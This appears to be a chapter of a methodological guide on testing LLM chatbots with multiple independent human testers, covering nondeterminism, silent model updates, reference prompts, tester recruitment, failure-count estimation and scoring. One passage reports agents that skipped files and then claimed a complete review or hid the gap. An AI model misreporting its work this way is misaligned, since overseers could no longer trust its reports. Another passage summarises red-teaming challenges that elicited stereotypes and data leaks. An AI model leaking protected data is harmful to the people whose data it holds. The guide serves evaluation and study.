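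If a tester asks the same question five times in one chat, later answers can draw on earlier ones, so the five runs are not independent. In *Freely accessible large language models for parent education in pediatric immune thrombocytopenia*, Dinç, Akay and Ates (2026) handled this in free web apps by asking every question in a new chat or after clearing the earlier conversation. They also opened a new account for Claude. Where an app did not reveal its hidden instructions or sampling settings, they recorded "not disclosed". They asked each question only once, so they could not measure how much the answers varied.

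Hidden reasoning can use up a model's output limit before the answer appears. In Suzuki's main experiment, 39 calls to two OpenAI models reached a limit of 16,384 tokens without producing a usable answer. A tester with a lower limit would see more of these failures and might blame the prompt.

### Why identical prompts get different answers

A temperature of 0 does not make runs identical, so the organiser needs to know how much variation remains. In *Non-Determinism of “Deterministic” LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2025) tested five models on eight sets of multiple-choice questions, ten times each, at a temperature of 0 and with a fixed *seed*, the number that starts the random draws. The models are now old, but the two measures of agreement are still useful. TARr@10 is the percentage of questions on which all ten raw texts are identical, and TARa@10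 is the percentage on which all ten contain the same final answer.

For GPT-4o on a navigation task, all ten runs gave identical wording on 46.0% of questions (TARr@10) and the same answer on 99.6% (TARa@10). On college mathematics, the figures were 0% and 50.0%. On some tasks, a model's accuracy differed by 5 to 15 points between its best and worst run. Longer outputs tended to be less stable. Both agreement rates tend to fall as runs are added, so a figure from five runs is not comparable with one from ten.

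A major cause of different outputs at temperature 0 is rounding that varies with a server's load. The server processes several users' requests together as a *batch*, and the size of the batch changes the order in which numbers are added, which affects the rounding. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, demonstrates this with 1,000 runs of a Qwen model at temperature 0, using the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman". The runs produced 80 different texts, all identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 runs gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

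After the company replaced the routines with ones that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. The fix slows the server down. In a separate speed test, 1,000 short answers took 42 seconds with the improved version instead of 26.

Suzuki confirmed the explanation on a single server by changing only this feature. With it switched on, eight simultaneous streams of requests to the open-weight model Gemma 4 31B produced 350 answers that exactly matched the earlier sequential runs. Switching it off made the text vary on 58 of 70 prompts and the model's verdict vary on 5. An organiser who needs exact repetition can get it this way, but only by running an open-weight model on hardware they control. The hardware also has to stay the same. Moving Suzuki's whole document-checking system to a different type of graphics processor changed 34 of 776 verdicts.

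The evidence from October 2026 is less encouraging for commercial models. Suzuki tested 14 *deployments*, each a combination of a model and a route to it, such as Claude Opus 5.5 through Amazon's cloud. Each deployment had to read documents about blood glucose meters and decide whether they met a requirement, answering "Satisfied", "Not satisfied" or "Cannot determine". Suzuki sent the same 70 prompts five times on each of two consecutive days, and 12 of the 14 deployments changed their verdict on at least one prompt. On the first day, the number of prompts with a changed verdict ranged from 0 to 18 per deployment.

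Eight deployments rejected a temperature setting of 0, and four accepted it but ignored it. Only Claude Haiku 4.5, an older model, ran at temperature 0 through both of its routes, and through one of them it still changed its verdict on four prompts. With less reasoning, verdicts changed on more prompts in seven of the eight deployments that allowed the reduction.

The quoted evidence was less stable than the verdicts. Claude Opus 5.5, through Anthropic's own API, changed its verdict on 11 prompts but cited different passages on 23. Two runs can produce the same answer of 450 euros but cite different rules, which matters if employees have to justify their claims. Suzuki's employer sells a repeatable alternative, so Suzuki has a commercial interest in the problem, but the experiment is simple enough for others to check.

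Exact text matching is little help in a study of ordinary use. In *Ask Again* (2026), which repeated questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, fewer than 0.1% of pairs of answers were identical. Temperature alone can cause this. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that, with the prompt unchanged, the share of distinct texts from GPT-4o-mini, an older model, rose from 24% at temperature 0 to 99% at 0.7. Changing the prompt at temperature 0 raised it only to 57%. Testers should therefore compare the claims in their answers, and they need repeats to measure the random variation that remains even at temperature 0.

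### Web apps, mobile apps and different days

If Ben uses a laptop and Carla a phone, the interface may contribute to their disagreement. In *Large Language Models for Traumatic Dental Injuries Across Web‐Based and Mobile‐Based Interfaces*, Cekic, Kumru and colleagues (2026) asked four models 20 questions about dental injuries through both web and mobile interfaces. They repeated the questions at nine o'clock on five consecutive mornings in May 2025, collecting 800 answers in total. Two dentists specialising in root canal treatment rated the quality of answers to the ten open-ended questions from 1 to 5, and answers to the ten yes–no questions were marked against an answer key.

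ChatGPT-4o's open-ended answers averaged 3.65 on the web and 3.23 on the phone. Qwen2.5-Max did better on the phone, averaging 4.32 against 4.08 on the web. The other two models' scores did not differ significantly between interfaces. Accuracy on the yes–no questions was between 86% and 91%, also with no significant difference between interfaces.

These figures don't show that the interface caused the differences. The researchers used one account for the web and another for the phone, so a difference between the accounts, such as access to another version of the model, would look the same as an effect of the interface. Using two accounts on each interface would have helped them tell these apart. They also asked each question only once a day, so they couldn't separate changes between days from ordinary variation between runs.

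Their figures for consistency over time need particular caution. They report an intraclass correlation of 0.42 for the quality of Qwen2.5-Max's answers on the phone and treat it as the highest consistency of any model. But the published variances give 0.42 only if you divide the variance between days by the sum of that variance and the unexplained variance: 0.243 / (0.243 + 0.330) ≈ 0.42. If the columns are labelled correctly, a higher value means that quality varied more from day to day, so it indicates less consistency. The yes–no questions don't have this problem, because their consistency was measured with Fleiss' kappa, which shows agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1. Kappa was 1 for Qwen2.5-Max on both interfaces, while for DeepSeek-V3 it was 0.75 on the web and 0.42 on the phone.

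Testers can separate variation between days from variation within a day by doing several runs on each of two days. In Suzuki's experiment, 13 of the 14 deployments changed their verdicts no more between days than within a day. *Ask Again* found no drift over shorter periods, within batches of repeats that typically took three to seven minutes. Answers further apart in time were no less alike than those closer together.

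Gemini 3.8 Flash's results show why it is still worth testing on a second day. Within each day, the model gave the same verdict in all five runs of every prompt through both of Google's routes. But the verdict changed between days on one prompt through one route and on two prompts through the other, although the model name stayed the same. With only one day of testing, those verdicts would have seemed perfectly repeatable. If Ana tests on Monday and Ben on Tuesday, such a change would look like an effect of Ben's wording. Testers should therefore work on the same days or spread their runs over the same period.

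### Hosts and unannounced updates

Any company with suitable hardware can serve an open-weight model, so services offered under the same model name can differ. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) lists what a host may do: compress the model, train it further, add safety filters, rewrite prompts, change default settings or pass requests to a related model. Compression, or *quantisation*, stores the model's internal numbers with less precision, for example in 4 bits each instead of 16. This makes the model cheaper to run but can change its answers.

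Some requests may not reach the named model. *Forty Questions* (2026) tested models through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many hosts. On the day of the audit, four of ten calls to Llama 4 Maverick had token counts matching those of a service running Gemma 4, a different company's model. Those calls had not specified a host. Some hosts also inserted text before the user's message, and five models received the date even though it did not show up on the bill. Testers who use such a gateway should name one host and forbid substitutes.

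Even a proprietary model's repeatability can depend on the service used to access it. In Suzuki's tests, the full text of Claude Haiku 4.5's responses varied between runs on 31 of 70 prompts through Anthropic's API, but on only 2 through Amazon Bedrock with the same version and settings. The other six models showed no clear difference between services.

Hosts of the same model can produce different output without any of them being at fault. *DiFR* (2025) sent 2,000 prompts to five public hosts of Llama 3.1 8B and compared the output with that of its own copy of the model. It warns that a large divergence may come from heavy compression or from a harmless difference in how the host formats a conversation. The comparison can show that two testers have different configurations, but not which configuration is better.

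The same host can also change a model without notice. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports hourly checks of 189 services from ten providers over more than four months. The checks detected likely changes at a rate of 2.2 per service per year at Fireworks, 1.3 at Azure and 0.8 at Chutes. If changes arrive at random, the highest of these rates gives about an 8% chance of a change during a two-week exercise and about 42% during a three-month one.

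Such changes can be serious. Chauvin and colleagues report that altered system prompts reached users of Grok on the social network X three times in 2025. The company attributed two of these incidents to rogue employees, and a faulty update caused the third. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) adds that infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded Claude's answers the same year. The bugs went undetected for weeks and, at their peak, affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A fault like this would affect some testers' runs but not others.

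Testers should save the model label with every answer because a new label can reveal a change of model, but the model may also change while its label stays the same. In *Ask Again*, the label changed within 101 of 1,200 batches of repeated questions, almost always in Gemini. Perplexity showed no label.

### Choosing and reading reference prompts

Reference prompts let testers check that they are using the same model without relying on labels. Every tester runs the same fixed prompts at the start and end of the exercise. If a tester's outputs differ between the two runs, this suggests that the model or its configuration changed in between. Differences between testers' outputs at the same time suggest that their configurations never matched.

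The choice of prompt decides how much the check can detect. Almost any model will name the capital of France correctly, so that question would miss most changes. The most sensitive prompts are those on which two answers nearly tie. Suppose a model can answer only "Yes" or "No", and its raw score for "Yes" exceeds its score for "No" by *g*. At temperature *T*, the probability of "Yes" is

P(Yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−g/T))

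With an exact tie, *g* is 0 and the probability of "Yes" is 50%. If a small update raises *g* to 0.1, the probability becomes 52.5% at a temperature of 1, and confirming that shift would take thousands of runs. At a temperature of 0.1 it becomes 73%, and at 0.01 it exceeds 99.9%. If *g* had started at 5, the answer would have been "Yes" more than 99% of the time before and after the update, at any of these temperatures.

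Chauvin and colleagues prove a general version of this result and turn it into a procedure. They send each random input three times at the lowest available temperature and keep the inputs that produce more than one answer. For most of the commercial services they tried, this took fewer than 1,500 requests. An organiser using an app can do something similar by hand, trying a few dozen forced choices, such as "Pick heads or tails and reply with one word", and keeping those that get different answers. At an app's default temperature, these prompts will detect only larger changes.

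Harmless variation in the server also affects the results of sensitive prompts. *Forty Questions* notes that this variation moves probabilities most when they lie between 0.1 and 0.9, where near-ties fall. Before the exercise, the organiser should run the reference prompts at several times of day to see how much the results normally fluctuate.

A reasonable set of four would contain two near-ties, a question about today's date and a fixed version of one shared task. The date question can reveal that one tester's configuration supplies the date and another's does not. The fixed task, such as Ana's hotel question, shows whether a change affects what the testers are studying.

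The organiser can use a *permutation test* to tell a change from sampling noise. Suppose 12 testers run the heads-or-tails prompt five times each at the start and get "heads" in 42 of 60 runs. At the end, they get it in 24 of 60. If nothing changed, the labels "start" and "end" are arbitrary. The organiser therefore pools the 120 answers, shuffles them, splits them into two groups of 60 and records the difference in the number of "heads". Over thousands of shuffles, a difference of 18 or more occurs only about twice in a thousand, so the model or its configuration has probably changed.

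Five runs from one tester are too few to support that conclusion. If Ben gets "heads" in four of five runs at the start and two of five at the end, the drop is even larger, from 80% to 40%. But randomly shuffling his ten answers between the start and the end would give a difference at least that large more than half the time. To check whether one tester has a different model from the rest, the organiser needs perhaps 20 or 30 runs from that tester, which is practical only for very short answers.

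Testing several prompts raises the risk of a false alarm. With four independent prompts and a 5% threshold for each, the chance of wrongly detecting a change on at least one is about 19%. Dividing the threshold by the number of prompts, to 1.25% each, brings the overall risk back to about 5%. When testers use different configurations, the organiser should shuffle each tester's answers separately, so that existing differences between testers don't distort the result.

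Some APIs report the probabilities of the most likely tokens as well as the chosen token, which makes the check much more powerful. In a 2025 study, Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x" and recorded the logarithms of these probabilities for the first token of the reply. They averaged these values over repeated requests, measured how far the averages had moved and applied a permutation test. With ten requests on each side, the method outperformed two more expensive ones and could detect a single step of additional training. Only 23% of the services they could reach through OpenRouter returned token probabilities.

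Organisers who must use several hosts can run a larger automated comparison before the testers start. *Token Arena* (2026) uses 1,024 fixed prompts to compare each host's token probabilities with those of the developer's own service. It converts the difference to a score out of 100 and flags any hosted model that scores below 95 as compressed or modified. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a statistical test for open-weight models that works from the output text, but the organiser needs a trusted copy of the model for comparison.

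Differing answers to reference prompts are stronger evidence that a model has changed than matching answers are that it hasn't. *Broken on Arrival* (2026) cites a study that found output-based checks to be unreliable when a host compresses a model or replaces it for only some requests. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes recognising a different model from noticing drift within one model. Eight well-chosen questions can do the first with over 95% accuracy among 42 versions. Four reference prompts can expose a large change, but they cannot prove that the model stayed the same.

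If the reference prompts reveal a change, the core answers may still be usable. The organiser can rerun the prompts daily during the exercise to narrow down when the change happened, then analyse the answers from before and after it separately. This works only if the testers saved a date and time with each answer, and if the change didn't happen after one group of testers had finished and before another started.

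## Choosing the testers and how many to recruit

Recruiting more testers helps only if they work independently. Twelve people give the organiser twelve chances to learn something new about the model if each writes a prompt from scratch, but little more than one if they all adapt the same example.

### Keeping testers independent

Testers are independent if nothing one of them does affects what another types. They should not share drafts, example prompts or early results until everyone has handed in their answers. If Carla posts her 510-euro answer in a group chat, Ben may start mentioning colleagues in his own prompts, and a failure that one person found by accident will look common. Or he may avoid the subject because Carla has already covered it.

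Testers also need to have no stake in the outcome. An employee whose bonus depends on the chatbot's launch may drop an awkward question early, while someone paid for each failure has a reason to contrive failures. A flat fee for completed runs avoids both problems.

Even careful organisers can undermine testers' independence in the briefing. A sample prompt is as risky as a detailed task description, because testers will copy its wording. Telling testers that the chatbot may be too agreeable is just as harmful, because they will all look for that failure. It is safer to use an unrelated task, such as finding a recipe, to show them how to save answers and open a new chat.

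### Whom to recruit

Experts can recognise a wrong answer, but they rarely ask questions the way a beginner does. A travel manager would include the nightly rate, and so would never see what happens when Ben leaves it out. Ordinary users do leave out such details, as in the Oxford study of medical questions, but they may not notice a wrong answer. So it often makes sense to have users write the prompts and experts judge the answers.

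The developer's staff cost little to recruit and can work with confidential material. But they know the system's vocabulary and weak points, and they have a stake in the result. They are most useful for trying out the tasks before the test. If they also take part in the test, the organiser should report their results separately.

The testers' dialect matters too. In *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), people played customers of an online shop who needed an AI agent to change or return an order. The agent, which ran on the older model GPT-4o, succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The difference remained statistically significant after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Among participants aged 55 and over, the rates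 were 52.1% and 33.4%, although the second figure comes from only 22 people. Differences between young adults in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria were smaller and not statistically significant.

### Recruiting across countries: the Singapore challenges

Singapore has twice brought together testers from across Asia for red-teaming exercises. The government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) ran the first in late 2024 with Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that works on AI evaluation. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), a paper on public red teaming, counts it among the largest public exercises of its kind up to then.

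According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Executive Summary*, 54 experts from nine countries, in fields such as linguistics, sociology and cultural studies, took part in person. More than 300 people from seven countries joined online. A partner institute in each of the nine countries helped IMDA find suitable experts. This is a practical way to recruit abroad, but partners may choose people they already know. According to the University of Tokyo (2024), Japan's six participants came from two universities, a research centre for language models, the national AI safety institute and a deep learning association.

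The participants looked for cultural stereotypes in four models, in English and a language of their region. IMDA told them to write as ordinary users would, which makes the exercise closer to a round-robin test than most red teaming is. However, the experts had already met in online workshops to agree on the main concerns for each country, so they began with shared ideas about what to look for.

They also competed for points. The scoring rewarded a wide range of categories, many prompts in each and varied wording. It also favoured prompts that worked in a single message, because these would be easier to turn into a benchmark. IMDA reports that 86.1% of the successful attempts took a single message, but the scoring probably raised that share.

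Regional languages accounted for 69.4% of the successes and English for 30.6%. IMDA takes this as a sign that safeguards are weaker outside English, but notes that the participants' language skills also played a part. These are shares of all successes, so they do not show how often attempts in each language succeeded.

The second challenge had more than 80 participants from 14 countries, again with partner institutes, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026). It tested whether simulated apps would leak protected data. Participants attempted seven tasks in English and regional languages, and the points for each task depended on how many people solved it. Prizes went to the top three individuals in English and the top participants from each country in the regional languages. One app kept its data protected for more than an hour in English but leaked it immediately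 in Khmer.

A round-robin organiser could copy the use of partner institutes and bilingual testers. When the same person gives a model a task in two languages, differences between people cannot explain a difference between the results. The workshops and prizes suit a search for weaknesses, but they would undermine a comparison of independent users.

### The chance of finding a failure

A *failure type* is a class of faulty answers that the organiser judges to be the same problem, such as "refuses the whole claim when only part of it is over the limit". Let *p* be the probability that a tester meets a particular failure type at least once in all their runs. The tester misses it with probability 1 − *p*. If *n* testers are independent, they all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one of them meets it is

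1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Chance per tester (*p*) | 5 testers | 12 testers | 20 testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 84% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 0.10 | 41% | 72% | 88% |
| 0.02 | 10% | 22% | 33% |

A study needs 29 testers to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure at least once if each tester has a 10% chance of encountering it, and 149 if each has a 2% chance. The rarer failure may still matter, since in a company of 10,000 employees it could affect about 200 people.

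If a failure occurs only in one language, only testers who use that language count towards *n*. If four of 20 testers speak Polish and each has a 10% chance of encountering a failure that occurs only in Polish, the group will miss it about two times in three.

### Do five testers suffice?

The same formula is behind a long dispute in usability testing, in which observers note the problems people have when trying out a website or program. Nielsen (2000), in *Why You Only Need to Test with 5 Users*, reported that a single user revealed 31% of the problems on average across many projects. At that rate, five users would find about 85%. Nielsen recommended running three rounds of five users, and fixing problems after each round, instead of one round of 15.

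Those rounds would suit a developer who can rewrite the chatbot's hidden instructions after each one, but not a comparison between testers, because later testers would be using a different configuration.

The average of 31% is also a poor guide when some failures are much easier to find than others. Suppose a model has five obvious failure types, with *p* = 0.6, and five rare ones, with *p* = 0.02. The average is 0.31, so the formula predicts that five testers will find 84% of them. But on average they would find about 99% of the obvious ones and 10% of the rare ones, or 54% overall. With 20 testers, the formula predicts nearly 100%, but the expected result is 67%.

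When *p* varies between failures, using the average *p* underestimates how many failures the testers will miss. The chance of a miss, (1 − *p*)ⁿ, falls steeply at first as *p* rises and then levels off, so rare failures add more misses than obvious ones remove.

Later studies found that five users can miss many problems. Faulkner (2003), in *Beyond the five-user assumption*, tested 60 users and drew random groups from them. Some groups of five found 99% of the problems, and others only 55%. The worst group of ten found 80%, and the worst group of 20 found 95%. Center Centre's *Eight is Not Enough* reports that 18 users of a music shopping site ran into 247 obstacles. The first five users found only 35% of the problems, and serious new ones kept turning up late in the testing. The testers estimated that the site had more than 600 problems. If these had been equally easy to find, each user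 would have had at most about a 3% chance of running into any one of them, a tenth of Nielsen's average.

*Why and when five test users aren't enough*, by Woolrych and Cockton, found that the formula predicted the number of problems in some of their data but was misleading once they considered how frequent and severe the problems were. Five testers may therefore be enough for a quick check of a new chatbot, but they cannot show that it has no serious failures.

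Nielsen limited the rule to users who behave in similar ways. He advised testing three or four users from each group if there were two groups, and three from each if there were more. These numbers are too small to find rare failures in a language model reliably. If each tester has a 10% chance of finding a failure specific to their group, three testers together have only a 27% chance of finding it.

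### Why independent teams report different problems

Usability researchers have also compared what separate teams find in the same product. Rolf Molich, a Danish usability consultant, began a series of such studies, the Comparative Usability Evaluations, in 1998. In the first, four teams examined a desktop calendar and reported 162 problems. Only one was reported by all four teams. Sauro's *How Large Is the Evaluator Effect in Usability Testing?* measures the overlap between two teams as the number of problems both found divided by the number at least one found. The average across all pairs of teams was about 4%.

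Teams that each find a small share of a long list of problems will mostly find different ones, so low overlap does not prove that they did poor work. If two independent teams each find any given problem with probability *p*, they both find it with probability *p*², and at least one finds it with probability 2*p* − *p*². The expected overlap is therefore roughly *p*/(2 − *p*), which is 5% at *p* = 0.1 and 18% at *p* = 0.31.

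In the fourth study in Molich's series, 17 teams reported 340 problems with a hotel's website, 61 of them serious or critical. According to A List Apart, finding all 61 would have taken all 17 teams, so each team found at least one serious or critical problem that the others missed.

Part of the disagreement comes from judgement. In *The evaluator effect in usability studies*, Jacobsen, Hertzum and John gave four evaluators the same four videotaped sessions. Together the evaluators listed 93 problems. Only 20% of these were on all four lists, and 46% were on just one. Molich later had 35 professionals watch the same five videos of people using a car rental site. They found more than 200 problems, few of which appeared in more than half of the reports, and they often disagreed about how serious a problem was.

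Sauro collected 33 such results. The median overlap was 27% overall and 59% in the studies where evaluators had watched the same sessions. A round-robin organiser can avoid much of this disagreement by collecting the full text of every answer. If Ana, Ben and Carla each send only a list of problems, nobody can tell whether the chatbot behaved differently for each of them or they disagreed about what counts as a problem.

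### Estimating what nobody found

Ecologists have a similar problem when they want to know how many species live in a forest but have only seen the ones in their traps. The statistician Anne Chao developed an estimate that uses the rarest finds. For a round-robin test, each tester replaces a trap and each failure type replaces a species. The organiser records whether each tester met each failure type, ignoring how many times. Chao and Colwell (2017), in *Thirty years of progeny from Chao's inequality*, give the formula as

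estimated total = *S* + ((*T* − 1)/*T*) × *Q*₁²/(2*Q*₂)

where *S* is the number of failure types found, *T* is the number of testers, *Q*₁ is the number of types that exactly one tester found and *Q*₂ is the number that exactly two found. Suppose 20 testers find 42 failure types, of which 24 turned up for one tester and 8 for exactly two. The estimate is

42 + (19/20) × 24²/(2 × 8) = 42 + 34.2 ≈ 76

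so at least 34 failure types probably remain unfound.

The 24 types found only once average 24/20 = 1.2 per tester, so a 21st tester should also find about 1.2 new types. Dividing this by the chance that a tester meets any particular unfound type gives the total number of unfound types. That chance is unknown, but for the types found once it is approximately 2*Q*₂/((*T* − 1)*Q*₁) = 16/(19 × 24), or 3.5%. If the unfound types are as easy to meet as those found once, there must be 1.2/0.035, or about 34 of them.

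The types nobody found are probably harder to find than the others, so the estimate of 76 is a lower bound. If a tester's chance of finding each unfound type is 2% instead of 3.5%, for example, it takes 60 of them to produce 1.2 new ones per tester. The estimate is also rough, since Chao and Colwell's formula gives a 95% confidence interval of 54 to 138.

The same figures are useful for deciding whether to recruit more people. Recruiting 20 more testers would find about 17 new types, while reaching 90% of the estimated 76 would take about 44 more testers. The true total may be higher than 76, so finding 90% of all the failure types could take many more. For example, if 60 types were still unfound and each tester had a 2% chance of finding each one, it would take about 88 more testers. Extra testers also make the comparison between users more precise, which can justify recruiting them even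 when they find few new failures.

All of this depends on how the organiser sorts faulty answers into types. Suppose two testers met the same failure, but the organiser recorded it as "refuses the whole claim" for one and "ignores the part within the limit" for the other. One type found twice would become two types found once each. *S* would rise to 43 and *Q*₁ to 26, *Q*₂ would fall to 7, and the estimate would rise from 76 to 89. With three such mistakes, it would be about 131. Merging different failures into one type lowers the estimate.

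Biologists have this problem in genetic sequencing, where reading errors can look like species that were found only once but do not exist. Chiu and Chao (2016), in *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors*, estimate the true number of one-time finds from the numbers of species found two, three and four times. This estimate is reliable only if those other counts are accurate, so an organiser should still agree on the rules for matching failures first. Only one of the studies Sauro reviewed explained its method for deciding whether two descriptions referred to the same problem.

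In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) applied Chao's method to language models, but they counted instructions that improve a prompt rather than failures. They accepted an instruction only if it repeatedly changed the model's behaviour, and they matched similar instructions by their shared words. They stress that their estimate covers only what the same search process could still find. Similarly, results from 20 English-speaking office workers cannot be used to estimate the failures that Polish-speaking drivers would meet.

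Testers who copy each other make the search look more complete than it is. If six of the 24 one-time finds spread to a second tester through a shared example, *Q*₁ falls to 18 and *Q*₂ rises to 14. The estimate drops from 76 to 53, although nobody has found anything new.

### Can simulated users replace people?

A language model can play the user, which costs far less than recruiting people. Many benchmarks for AI agents work this way. In τ-bench, for example, one model plays a customer who wants to change a flight or return a purchase, and another plays the customer service agent.

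In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced the simulated customers with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. They compared the people with 31 simulators on style, on how they gave information, asked for clarification, reacted to errors and rated the agent, and on how often the agent succeeded with them. On a combined scale from 0 to 100, separate groups of people scored 92.7 for how closely they matched each other, while the best simulator scored 76.0.

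The simulators were too polite and too alike. They gave complete information at the start, showed little real uncertainty and quietly tried something else when the agent made a mistake, whereas people were more likely to object. Overall, agents succeeded more often with simulated users than with people, and the simulators gave higher ratings. These are serious defects for a round-robin test, because vague openings and missing facts are what human testers contribute. If a failure appears only when a user leaves out a fact, and the simulator never does, *p* is zero and adding more simulated testers will not reveal the failure.

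Seshadri and colleagues show that the choice of simulator also affects the result. The same agent's success rate on 115 shopping tasks was 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the user and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. The researchers also had people attempt 18 of the tasks. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of American participants on tasks where it had never succeeded with a simulated user, and with only 39.0% on tasks where it had succeeded in three of five simulated runs.

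The first of these gaps may be partly due to how the researchers chose the hardest tasks. They picked tasks that all five simulated runs had failed, and some of those failures were probably bad luck, so a new set of simulated runs would also have produced some successes. This explains less well the differences between groups of people, who drew on the same 18 tasks. The average gap between simulated and human success rates was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. An organiser who relied on simulation would therefore get the least accurate results for the group that the agent served worst.

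The models in both studies are no longer current, and newer ones may be better at imitating people. But Zhou and colleagues found that, outside the GPT series, models that were stronger in general did not reliably imitate users more realistically. They cite a 2025 study by Naous and colleagues, which also found that better assistants do not make better simulators of users.

Training a model to imitate users may help more. *UserProxyBench* (2026), a benchmark for simulated users, cites two 2026 studies in which such models were more human-like than ordinary assistants told to play a user. Zhou and colleagues' results were less encouraging, with their four specialised models scoring between 46.9 and 67.2. At least three of these had only seven or eight billion parameters, so their small size may explain some of the difference.

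For now, simulated users are better suited to preparing a round-robin test than to taking part in it. They can reveal an impossible task or a broken recording form before the organiser pays any human testers. UserProxyBench checks whether a simulator follows its instructions, which matters for this preparation, but a simulator can follow instructions without behaving realistically. If an organiser also includes simulated users in the main test, their results should go in a separate table, and these users should not count towards *n* or *T*.

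## Running the prompts and scoring the answers

Once the organiser has recruited the testers, the exercise runs in this order:

1. Each tester writes all their prompts and hands them in before sending any of them to the model.
2. The tester opens a new chat for every run.
3. The tester sends each prompt the agreed number of times.
4. The tester saves every exchange in full, with its date, time and configuration.
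5. Scorers mark the answers without knowing who wrote the prompts.

Handing in the prompts before running them locks their wording. If Ben got a refusal, he could otherwise reword his question until he got a sensible reply and submit only the last version. His results would then show how the chatbot performs after several attempts, while most employees ask once. If he finds a mistake in a locked prompt, such as the wrong number of nights, he can hand in a corrected version, but the organiser should keep the answers to both versions. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science similarly advises evaluators who refine a test between runs to document what they changed, why, and how it affected the results.

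A full record matters most when the model works as an agent. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) had 12 models review collections of files, usually 20 times per task because the tools offered no way to repeat a run exactly. The agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the final report either claimed a complete review or did not mention the gap. A tester who saved only the final reply could not have identified these runs, which the researchers found by logging every file the agents opened.

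Before scoring, the organiser removes the testers' names and shuffles the answers. Scorers still need to see the prompt, because whether asking for the nightly rate is a good reply, for example, depends on whether the tester already gave it. A prompt's style can reveal its author, so scorers should preferably not know the testers.

### Conversations with several turns

Real users often reply to the first answer, which limits what a tester can repeat. Suppose Ben asks whether the company covers his bill but doesn't mention the nightly rate. In three runs out of five the chatbot asks for the rate, and in the other two it refuses the claim. His next message, "170 euros", makes sense only in the three conversations where the chatbot asked for the rate.

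The tester can repeat only the opening message, but this measures how repeatable the first reply is, not later ones. To test a later reply, the tester can restore the saved conversation up to that point, though many apps don't allow this, and send the next message again. This keeps the input identical each time, but the result applies only to that one history. The tester can also replay all of the user's messages regardless of the replies, as OpenAI did when it tested Claude. This is easy to automate but can produce conversations that no person would have.

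Finally, the tester can start again with the same goal and respond naturally each time. This is closest to ordinary use, but some of the variation comes from the tester. The organiser can limit that variation by deciding in advance which facts the tester may reveal and when to stop, for example after four messages or as soon as the chatbot names an amount. A reasonable compromise is to run every opening five times and continue one or two of those runs into full conversations.

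Whoever scores a later reply should see the whole conversation. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had judge models rate each reply to two-part questions ten times, but showed the judges the second part without the first. One judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, changed its score at least once for 17.7% of the second replies, compared with 11.4% of the first.

### Pass and fail criteria

The organiser should write the criteria before anyone has seen an answer, because scorers may be tempted to be lenient with a reply that sounds sensible. For the hotel bill, an answer could pass if it says the company pays 450 euros, or asks for the nightly rate when the prompt leaves it out. It would fail if it gives another amount, refuses the whole claim, or mentions 450 euros but tells the employee to claim 510. The criteria should also settle likely borderline cases, such as "up to 150 euros a night"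 without a total.

Trial answers reveal cases that nobody thought of. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, typically has people or AI systems answer its questions in two or three rounds, and revises the questions and scoring guidance after each round. Trial answers should come from people outside the test, so that the testers' prompts don't shape the criteria.

Longer instructions do not necessarily make a judge model more accurate. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) compared five ways of instructing a judge, using essays, biology answers and harmful requests that experts had already scored. A single plain rubric worked best, reducing the average error by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with baseline judges. Splitting the rubric into separate criteria did worse, as did having software optimise the wording.

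Some answers can't be scored as a pass or a fail, for example because the app crashed or the text stopped in mid-sentence. Scorers need to give these a third label and note the reason. A refusal counts as a fail, because the user received an unhelpful answer. If 900 of 1,200 answers pass, 240 fail and 60 get the third label, the pass rate is 75% of all answers but 79% of those that scorers could judge. The organiser should therefore publish all three counts.

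The organiser also needs a rule for rerunning failed attempts. Smyth and colleagues reran eight attempts that had produced no review and used the new results, which made almost no difference to their overall figures. In a study of ordinary use, it is better to keep the failed attempt in the table and record the rerun separately, because a real user would have received no answer.

### Agreement between scorers

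Two people should score at least a sample of the answers independently before discussing them. The percentage on which they agree can look impressive even if they rarely recognise the same failures, because two scorers who pass nearly everything will agree most of the time by chance. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed share of agreement and p_e is the share expected by chance. Suppose Dana and Eli each score the same 100 answers:

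| | Eli: pass | Eli: fail |
|---|---|---|
| Dana: pass | 80 | 5 |
| Dana: fail | 5 | 10 |

They agree on 90 answers, so p_o is 0.90. Each passes 85% of the answers. If they passed answers at random at that rate, both would pass an answer with probability 0.85² and both would fail it with probability 0.15², so p_e is 0.7225 + 0.0225 = 0.745. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) ≈ 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

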